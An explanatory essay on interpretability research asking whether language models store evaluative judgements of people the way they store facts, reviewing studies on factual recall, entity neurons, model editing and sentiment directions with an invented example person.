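# Whether language models store judgements of people and things the way they store facts about them

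## What would it mean for a model to store a judgement of someone?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As a by-product, it learns many facts about entities, meaning particular people, organisations, places and things that it can name. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it outputs "Paris", and researchers have a fairly good account of the steps in between. Models also output evaluations, such as descriptions of some people as admirable and others as crooks, and further training can make a model disparage someone it used to describe neutrally.

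It is much less clear what such training changes in the model. The model might now store "this person is bad" the way it stores "this tower is in Paris". It might have become harsher about everyone, or it might store no judgement and work one out from other facts when a question requires one. No published study seems to have trained a judgement of a named person into a model and then traced where it is stored, so most of the evidence comes from related questions.

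A judgement here is a representation of an entity as good or bad, or a disposition to treat it as good or bad. An attribute is a descriptive property, such as a person's profession or native language. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) makes the same distinction using ice cream, which a model may represent as cold or as good. Similarly, a model could store the facts that Dunstan Pryke, an invented person, ran a ferry company and falsified its safety records, and it could also store a judgement of him as bad.

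### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words ("Dunstan Pryke" might come to four of them), and it begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This first vector is context-free, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*: "bank" gets the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Every token position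 has its own stream. If h is the vector at the start of a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a query, which in effect specifies what information would be useful there, and compares it with a key at each position up to that point. Where the query and key match well, the model copies content from that position into the current token's stream. The vector at the last token of "Dunstan Pryke" can therefore carry the whole name, and the vector at a "he" two sentences later can carry information about Pryke.

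The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix that expands it, applies a non-linear function that suppresses weak signals, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and much of the research on factual recall points to them. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, the first matrix produces a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" signal, and the second turns this into a sum of several other signals, say 0.9 of "San Francisco", 1.0 of "completed in 1937" and 0.8 of "designed by Joseph Strauss". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

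The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and prompts don't change them afterwards. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Only the weights outlast the prompt, so a lasting judgement has to be in them. But researchers mostly measure activations. Beckmann and Queloz say of features in general that the weights encode them and the activations make them evident. So if the activations at Pryke's name look negative, the weights may hold a negative judgement that the name retrieves, or they may hold only facts, from which the early layers compute a judgement while processing the prompt.

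### Directions, probes and interventions

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. A vector's position along that line (its projection) measures how strongly the model represents the property. Valence, which is how positive or negative a model represents something to be, is an obvious candidate for such a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Models also seem to use more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap a little, and a strong signal along one produces a faint, spurious signal along others. A slightly negative value at Pryke's name might therefore be only a spurious signal from another direction.

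A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They could collect the activations for several hundred names of saints and swindlers, fit a probe to tell them apart, and apply it to Pryke. A high score would be hard to interpret because the probe may have picked up a correlated description ("has a criminal conviction") instead of an evaluation. Barez and colleagues also stress that even a probe that detects the right property does not show that later layers use it. One safeguard they describe is a control task, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels and check how accurate it still is.

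To test whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h, giving h + αv, and observe the output. They often compute v as the average activation over one kind of prompt minus the average over another. In the best-known case, a vector computed from prompts that a model refuses, minus matched prompts that it answers, can push the model towards or away from refusing requests in general. If steering works, it shows that the direction can influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what normally happens, since the added vector may work through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use.

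Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and finally runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

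The result of activation patching depends on which prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one shows where it processes the language. Comparing Pryke with a ferry owner who has a spotless record would not separate the effect of his crime from that of his bad reputation. They also explain that copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether those activations are sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary.

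Ablation is a cruder method. The experimenter replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts, or subtracts only the part along one direction. If the behaviour disappears, the activation mattered, but it may have mattered even if the behaviour persists, because other components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed.

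An adapter changes the weights instead. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), developers leave the original matrix W alone and train a small addition to it, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. A small adapter need not have a narrow effect, though, and the simplest case shows why. A rank-one adapter consists of two vectors, a and b, and it adds b to the layer's output in proportion to how far the incoming vector h lies along a:

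Wh + b(a·h)

Let b be the negative-valence direction. The adapter makes only Pryke look bad if a is a direction that only Pryke's name activates, but it makes everybody look bad if a is a direction that any person's name activates. The number of trained parameters is the same in both cases.

### Three meanings of "the model thinks Pryke is bad"

People use at least three different criteria for saying that a model "thinks" someone is bad, and a model can meet any one without meeting the others.

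One thing a model could store is a fact about someone's reputation. Suppose it completes "Public opinion of Dunstan Pryke is" with "very low". This describes what other people believe, and the model can store it in the same way as his place of birth. It doesn't need a negative representation of Pryke to do so, just as an encyclopedia can report the condemnation of Galileo without condemning him. The model could give this completion and still draft as warm a letter of reference for Pryke as it would for anyone else.

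Another possibility is negative valence in the activations at Pryke's name. Suppose the training texts mentioned him a handful of times, always near words like "drowned" and "fraud", and never reported what anyone thought of him. The vector at his name might then lie towards the negative end of the valence direction, though the model would have no fact about his reputation to report. A probe would detect the valence even if no later layer used it and the model therefore treated him like any other applicant.

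The third is a disposition to treat him worse. A developer could train a model to give short, discouraging answers to any request that mentions Pryke. The training might link the name directly to discouraging phrases, without involving valence, much as a company's chatbot can be trained to change the subject when a user mentions a competitor. If a user asked about Pryke's reputation, the answer might be that the model has no information. To find the disposition, one would have to give the model pairs of requests that differ only in the name and compare the answers.

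There is evidence that how models treat people differs from what they state, although it concerns social groups, not named individuals. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed almost perfectly, choosing "not enough info" on 98 per cent of ambiguous questions. They then had it write "black" or "white" after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In the response they print, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. In a further task, the model wrote profiles of two job candidates and recommended who should apply for which post. It tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for the lower-status job. Across eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested showed up in such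 decisions. Those models are now old, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap, and notes that explicit and implicit biases correlate only weakly in people, too.

Reputation and treatment can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), four models assigned the role of the stereotyped party in debates about terrorism. In languages with plenty of training text, they gave it to Arabs more than 89 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a model with no preference. But the prompts contained the label "stereotyped-region expert", so the models may have only recognised which group other people stereotype. The paper responds that the models also supplied elaborate justifications of their own, and that the group they picked sometimes changed with the language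 of the prompt, which is some evidence of more than recognition. A cleaner test would use neutral labels, as the paper suggests. A test on Pryke would have the same problem, because a model asked for "the villain of the ferry scandal" might only report his reputation.

### Three accounts of what training leaves behind

Suppose a developer trains a model on texts that call Pryke a bad man, and the model then treats him worse. There are three accounts of what changed in its weights.

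On the keyed-association account, the model retrieves the judgement when and only when it represents Pryke. The judgement is one more thing his name brings up, just as the Golden Gate Bridge brings up "San Francisco". In the rank-one adapter, this means that a is specific to him.

On the general-disposition account, training on Pryke has changed how the model evaluates many things, even when the prompt doesn't mention Pryke. This is plausible because refusal, which is also a broad tendency, can depend on a single vector, the refusal direction.

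On the constructed-judgement account, the weights store descriptive facts about Pryke (he ran ferries, he falsified records) but no verdict on him. The model derives a verdict from these facts and the context whenever a prompt calls for one. If so, training the model on insults that state no facts about him should have little lasting effect, unless the model treats the insults as evidence that he did something wrong.

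The accounts lead to different expectations in four kinds of test.

| Test | Keyed association | General disposition | Constructed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | No change | Harsher verdicts on them too | No change, unless their record resembles his |
| Paraphrased questions | Same verdict, as long as the wording leads the model to represent Pryke | Same harshness in any wording, even without his name | Verdict varies with the facts that the wording brings up |
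| Behaviour never trained | Changes only where later layers use the retrieved verdict | Changes widely | Changes where his record matters to the task |
| Removal by a small change to the weights | Possible, with other verdicts intact | Possible if one direction carries it, but verdicts on everyone shift | No verdict to remove; erasing the facts would remove its basis |

These are inferences from the accounts, and some are firmer than others. The clearest concerns unrelated people. If the model has also become negative about a blameless dentist, that rules out a pure keyed association, unless the dentist's name overlaps with Pryke's in the activations. Paraphrase is a weaker test because a keyed association could pass or fail it. "The man who owned the ferry company" should bring up a keyed verdict if the model resolves the description to Pryke, but not if training has tied the verdict to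 the spelling of his name, which would be a narrower kind of keyed association.

Keyed association and constructed judgement are the hardest pair to tell apart, because neither changes how the model judges the dentist. One test is to show the model the same falsified documents about a second, unknown ferry owner. If it constructs its judgements, it should judge him as harshly as Pryke, whereas if it relies on keyed association, it has no stored verdict on him to retrieve. Behaviour the model wasn't trained on also helps to distinguish the two. A model that derives its verdict from falsified safety records has a reason to advise against hiring Pryke as an inspector, but hardly any reason to give him a worse soup recipe. A model with a keyed verdict or a general disposition might give him a worse recipe too.

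The accounts can also be true together. Training may leave both a keyed verdict on Pryke and a slight harshness towards everyone, or a model may retrieve a verdict and then revise it in light of the prompt. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model could retrieve even a stored fact only under certain conditions, such as a particular year in the text, though they know of no test of this. A verdict that depended on context in that way would look constructed from the outside. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, which makes the removal test unreliable. Suppose a keyed verdict and a derivation from the facts can each produce the cold letter of reference alone. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate. Removing either route changes nothing, because the other still produces the letter, while restoring either one in a run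 that lacks both brings the letter back. An experimenter who deleted the keyed verdict and saw the same cold letter might therefore conclude that the verdict had never been there.

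## How do models store and recall facts about an entity?

Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model such as Llama 3.1 8B outputs "German". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses this example and summarises the usual account of how the model produces the answer. Merkel's name takes up several tokens, and the first could belong to any Angela. In the earliest layers, attention copies information from these tokens to the last token of the name. MLP layers then add Merkel's attributes, such as her nationality and profession, to the vector there, a stage researchers call enrichment. The last token of the prompt, "is", receives the information that the prompt concerns a mother tongue. In later layers, attention at "is" uses that information to extract "German" from the vector at Merkel's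 name.

In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes before the words that specify the attribute. Attention can't use later tokens, so the vector at her name can't depend on which attribute the prompt specifies, and the model has to add many attributes to that vector at once. If models retrieve judgements in the same way, a judgement of Dunstan Pryke, the invented ferry owner, could appear in the activations at his name even in a prompt about his shoe size.

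### MLP layers as key-value memories

The usual description of enrichment goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They rewrote the MLP's two matrix multiplications as a lookup. If x is the vector that enters the layer at some token, and one leaves out constant terms, then

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of the first matrix, K, is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of the second matrix, V, is its value. The product x·kᵢ measures how well the incoming vector x matches the key. The function f turns negative matches into zero, and the layer then adds up the values, each weighted by its key's match. Attention also has keys, but it computes them from each prompt, whereas these are fixed weights. A key and its value make up one neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as its vectors have entries,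 according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

If a key matched the vector at the end of "Angela Merkel" and its value pointed towards "German", the pair would add "German" whenever her name came up. The rank-one adapter from the previous section is also a key-value pair, with a as the key and b as the value, but it lacks the function f.

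To find out what the keys in a real model respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they retrieved the 25 text fragments from the training data that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, a key's fragments often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television series.

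The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the fragment best matching the key. In the upper layers, the two agreed for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons. This is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but most values still lack such a simple interpretation. A single neuron also seldom determines a layer's prediction. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons.

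Most of the patterns in this study were phrases and topics, not individuals. This matters for judgements because a key that responds to people convicted of fraud, with a negative value attached, would lead the model to judge Pryke and every other fraudster negatively. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an example with an individual, Michael Jordan, but describes it as a simplification, since real models spread each feature over many neurons.

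Two recent theoretical papers disagree about what an MLP would have to store. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP can serve as a perfect lookup table for facts made up of a subject, a relation and an attribute. The construction reserves three neurons for each possible pair of subject and attribute. When the MLP receives the vectors for the subject and the relation together, the right attribute gets a score of 4 and a wrong one gets a score of 1. This design needs many neurons, 150,000 for a thousand people and fifty languages, and the proof shows only that such a table is possible.

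*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on synthetic facts, that stored them differently. The initial vector for each subject came to contain all of its attributes, superimposed, and the MLP only selected the one that the prompt asked for. To check this, the experimenters replaced every fact with a random new one, wrote the new facts into the subjects' initial vectors and left the MLP unchanged. The model recalled a substantial share of the new facts. In such a model, a judgement of Pryke would be in the vector for his name, and the MLP would contain nothing about him. But each synthetic subject had its own vector, whereas everyone named Angela shares the initial vector for "Angela". Measurements on ordinary language models, described below, suggest that these models add most attributes in their layers.

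### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model turns a name into a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching in which the contrasting run uses a garbled version of the same prompt. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the initial vectors of the name, so that the model lost track of the subject and usually missed the answer. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one of the saved activations, and computed its indirect effect:

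IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there. The researchers then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the name, the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while the attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

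The noise hides the subject's identity, so a restored vector might bring back only that identity and not the fact about its location. To test this, the researchers also restored a vector at the name while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the low-layer vectors carried the identity of the Space Needle, and that the model needed the middle-layer MLPs to get from that identity to "Seattle".

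Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store factual associations and retrieve them at the last token of an entity's name. They conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well, and they supported their account by writing new facts into a single layer with a rank-one edit.

### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing finds activations that carry information. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied at which layers information moves from one token to another. They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to the name in a block of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced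 the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Preventing the last token from attending to the other words reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation (such as "mother tongue") first and about the name afterwards.

They also measured how much a model has added to a name by that point. For each subject, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. They then converted the vector at the name into a ranking of words, as the model does after its last layer, and calculated the attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 words that came from the collection. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's top words included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". The rate at the last token of a name rose through the layers to nearly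 50 per cent. The average of the name's initial vectors scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers must have supplied most of the attributes. In GPT-2, cancelling the MLP outputs in ten successive early layers lowered the rate by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for the attention outputs.

The attributes rate doesn't distinguish attributes from judgements. If the Wikipedia article on Pryke contained "ferry" and "disgraced", both words would count. Enrichment might therefore include some evaluative words, but a high rate can't show whether "disgraced" reports his reputation or is part of a negative evaluation of him.

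The last step, extraction, depends mostly on attention. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the vector that attention added at the last token had the right answer as its top word in at least one layer. The same was true of the MLPs in 31.3 per cent. Attention did more than copy the most prominent word from the name, since the answer had ranked only about 1,000th there on average. Some of the knowledge was also in the attention weights. In 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) mapped a token of the name to the answer. A search of only the MLP layers could therefore miss part of a stored judgement.

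Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that extraction is less selective than this account implies. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b. The model's score for each possible next word is roughly the sum of contributions from its components, so they could calculate how much each attention head added to the score of "Italy" after "The Colosseum is in the country of". They could also calculate how much of that contribution came from attending to "Colosseum" and how much from attending to "country".

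Four mechanisms contribute to the answer "Italy". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, including Spain, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also promote many countries. Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer alone, but together they favor "Italy" because it is both connected with the Colosseum and a country.

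Subject heads also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". If models extracted judgements in the same way, a stored negative judgement of Pryke would raise the scores of negative words even in sentences unrelated to his character, although other contributions would affect whether any of those words reached the output. Relation heads make judgements harder to measure, because after "As a person, Dunstan Pryke is" they would presumably promote both "kind" and "cruel" whoever the subject was. A high probability of "cruel" is therefore evidence of a judgement of Pryke only if it exceeds the probability for comparable people.

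### Decoding an attribute with a linear map

Once the vector at a name contains an attribute, the model still has to convert it into an answer, and for many attributes a very simple calculation comes close to what the model does. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it by

R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the name in some intermediate layer, and R(s) is an estimate of the final vector from which the model produces the answer. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix W and vector b. The researchers derived W from the model itself by calculating how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of s changes slightly, then averaging the results over eight examples. They did not fit W or b to correct answers. Because the estimates were too small, they also multiplied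 W by a constant.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, counting only the subjects for which the model gave the right answer. For 48 per cent of the relations, the linear map predicted the same next word as the full model for a majority of subjects. The same kind of map did much worse when applied to the initial vector of the name, before enrichment. They could also invert the map to change the model's answer. If o is the final vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", then adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the vector at "Miles Davis" should make the model output "guitar" as his instrument. In practice they used an approximate inverse.

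For other relations, such as a company and its chief executive, the map often failed even though the model answered correctly. A model can therefore encode similar-looking facts in quite different ways.

A linear probe for valence is a special case of such a map, in which W has one row and the output is a single number. "Is a bad person" might behave like "is the chief executive of" rather than like "plays the instrument". So even if a linear probe found no sign of a verdict at Pryke's name, the model might still have one and decode it in a more complicated way.

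### How local is a stored fact?

The studies so far point to a range of layers but show little of how the weights in those layers produce a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for an explanation at the level of neurons. They studied about the simplest case available, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport a named athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early MLP layers, after which a linear probe could read the sport from the last token of the name. But they could not explain how the neurons in those layers turned the name into the sport. They suggested that there may be little to explain, because an athlete's name gives hardly any clue to his sport and the model can only memorise the pairing. If training had tied a judgement of Pryke to his name just as arbitrarily, the way the model recalls it might be equally hard to explain.

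Newer evidence suggests that part of the process can be very local. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts of the form "The role of Donald Trump" and searched for the neuron most strongly and consistently active at the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities. When the researchers multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump only fell to 0.996. They found this kind of selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities.

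They also did the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X a vector averaged over many entities, and then activating the neuron for one of those entities. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The right answer was among the model's top five words for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated no neuron or another entity's neuron.

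These striking results need some qualification. Multiplying by −3 reverses and amplifies the neuron's effect, so it does more damage than removing the neuron would. In the replacement test, the researchers chose the strength of activation that worked best for each entity. Only 26 of the 48 people passed the test for selective loss. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share a neuron, so not every neuron is specific to one entity. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models.

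These neurons seem to provide access to an entity, and the facts themselves may be stored elsewhere. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the name of Paris in several languages led to another. This makes it more plausible that training could tie a judgement to a person and not just to a spelling. However, suppressing Pryke's neuron would not settle whether the model stores a judgement of him, because it would also cut off the facts the model could use to construct one.

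If a fact were in one layer, one would expect an edit to that layer to be the best way of changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they used causal tracing to estimate how much information each layer carried, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used the rank-one edit at various layers to install a false answer, and measured its success as

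(P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

The tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. This may be partly because edits worked at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing also explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing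 or strengthening a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information accumulates in the residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. The same caution should apply to judgements. If an experimenter made a model disparage Pryke by editing layer 6, that would show that a change to layer 6 can produce the judgement, but not that ordinary training would put it there. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they can't establish how models handle judgements.

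Hochman and colleagues looked more closely at which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They intervened on the vectors at the name in 2,000 prompts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They call their first operation "lock". It takes the vector h that leaves layer ℓ at the name and copies it into all the higher layers at that position:

h(ℓ + k) ← h(ℓ) for every k > 0

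The model then stops processing the name after layer ℓ but continues processing the rest of the prompt. If it still answers "German" for Merkel, the vector already held enough information to produce that answer. In the illustrated example, this first happens at layer 9. The average was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, so enrichment for a given fact usually finishes early.

The other operation, "isolate", tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses the activations from a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the answer is "English". The experimenter chooses a set of layers and passes the vector for Merkel through only those, feeding the output of each directly into the next. The skipped layers in between receive the vector for Gates instead, so the rest of the prompt can get only information about Gates from them. If the model still answers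 "German", the skipped layers are not necessary.

The search for a minimal set of layers starts with the initial vector for Merkel's name and skips as many layers as possible. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". The search therefore keeps layer 4 and continues from its output, from which the next jump can go as far as layer 8. The researchers call the resulting set of layers a path. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to finish by the layer that "lock" had identified, to look for alternative paths that end deeper in the model. They found a different path for the same fact in 80.1 per cent of cases in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen.

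| Average for each path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the initial vector | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which it ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The paper's title calls retrieval non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 per cent in Llama, where about two thirds were unbroken runs of early layers. The evidence that retrieval uses several layers is stronger. In most cases no single layer was enough, and paths are defined so that removing any layer destroys the answer. When the researchers gave the later layers the vector from the end of a primary path, but replaced everything before it with the activations for the other person, Llama missed the answer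 in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 per cent. Later tokens must therefore sometimes also draw on the name at intermediate stages.

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the early steps of the primary path also worked when followed by later steps from the alternative path. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this flexibility explains the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If a fact has to pass through several stages, an edit at any of them could change the answer, wherever the model stores the fact.

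Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs, without any intervention, or whether these paths are remnants of training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier vector instead of the one for Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, though the primary paths hardly changed. The search may also have missed some paths, because it always took the longest jump available and didn't try every combination of layers.

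The entity cells are compatible with these results, although the two studies used different models. A single early neuron could start the recall of everything about Merkel, and several later layers could then supply the details. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as gates to facts distributed through the model. A fact is specific to Merkel because the weights involved respond to her and not to other people, and those weights can be in one layer or in six.

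The same would hold for a judgement, so finding traces of a verdict on Pryke throughout the model would not yet be a reason to prefer a general disposition to a keyed association. But it would be another reason to distrust the removal test, because a verdict deleted from one layer could survive in the others.

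## How do models represent good and bad?

Studies of recall usually start with one name and one fact and look for the steps that connect them. Most research on valence instead compares a model's activations for many good things and many bad things. It usually finds that the activations differ along a direction, with favourable words or texts towards one end and unfavourable ones towards the other.

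### A direction for sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough early study of such a direction. It covers GPT-2 small and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but newer studies still use the same methods.

Their prompts followed a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the gaps with positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means, the same subtraction of averages that researchers use for steering vectors. Here h is the residual-stream vector at the adjective in some layer:

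v = mean(h at positive adjectives) − mean(h at negative adjectives)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels out anything the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being about a film, and leaves mostly the difference in sentiment. The projection of any other vector onto this difference, v, then serves as its sentiment score.

The researchers also found a direction in four other ways, including a linear probe and a method that trains the direction so that changing activations along it alters the model's output as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. A direction based on just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives gave sensible scores to the opening of *Harry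 Potter* in French.

A word's sentiment score depends on context, and the model revises it from layer to layer as it takes in the rest of the phrase. In "You never fail", the word "fail" had a negative score in the first layers of GPT-2 small and a positive one a few layers later. Tigges and colleagues tried 27 examples of this kind, and the difference-of-means score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 89 per cent of them.

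To find out whether the model uses the direction, they patched activations along it and left everything else alone. If v has length 1, and h′ is the vector from a review with the opposite sentiment, the change is

h ← h + (h′·v − h·v) v

They tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains real film reviews labelled for sentiment by people, using only phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly. Patching along the trained direction reversed 53.5 per cent of the model's predictions, compared with 17.4 per cent for the difference of means and 0.6 per cent for a random direction. The trained direction has an advantage because the researchers optimised it for this kind of intervention, and they warn that it may overfit. On the template prompts, the trained direction reversed 100 per cent of predictions and the difference of means reversed 81.8 per cent. The evidence that a sentiment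 direction exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of a model's behaviour depends on it.

In another experiment, removing the trained direction from the activations of Pythia-2.8b at every token and in every layer reduced the model's accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent on reviews it had previously classified correctly. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

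When researchers removed the model's sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model seems to store the preceding phrase's sentiment there and use it later. The researchers found the same pattern in short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, where the model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about a gala. Patching the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. When the researchers used full stops instead and added 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases.

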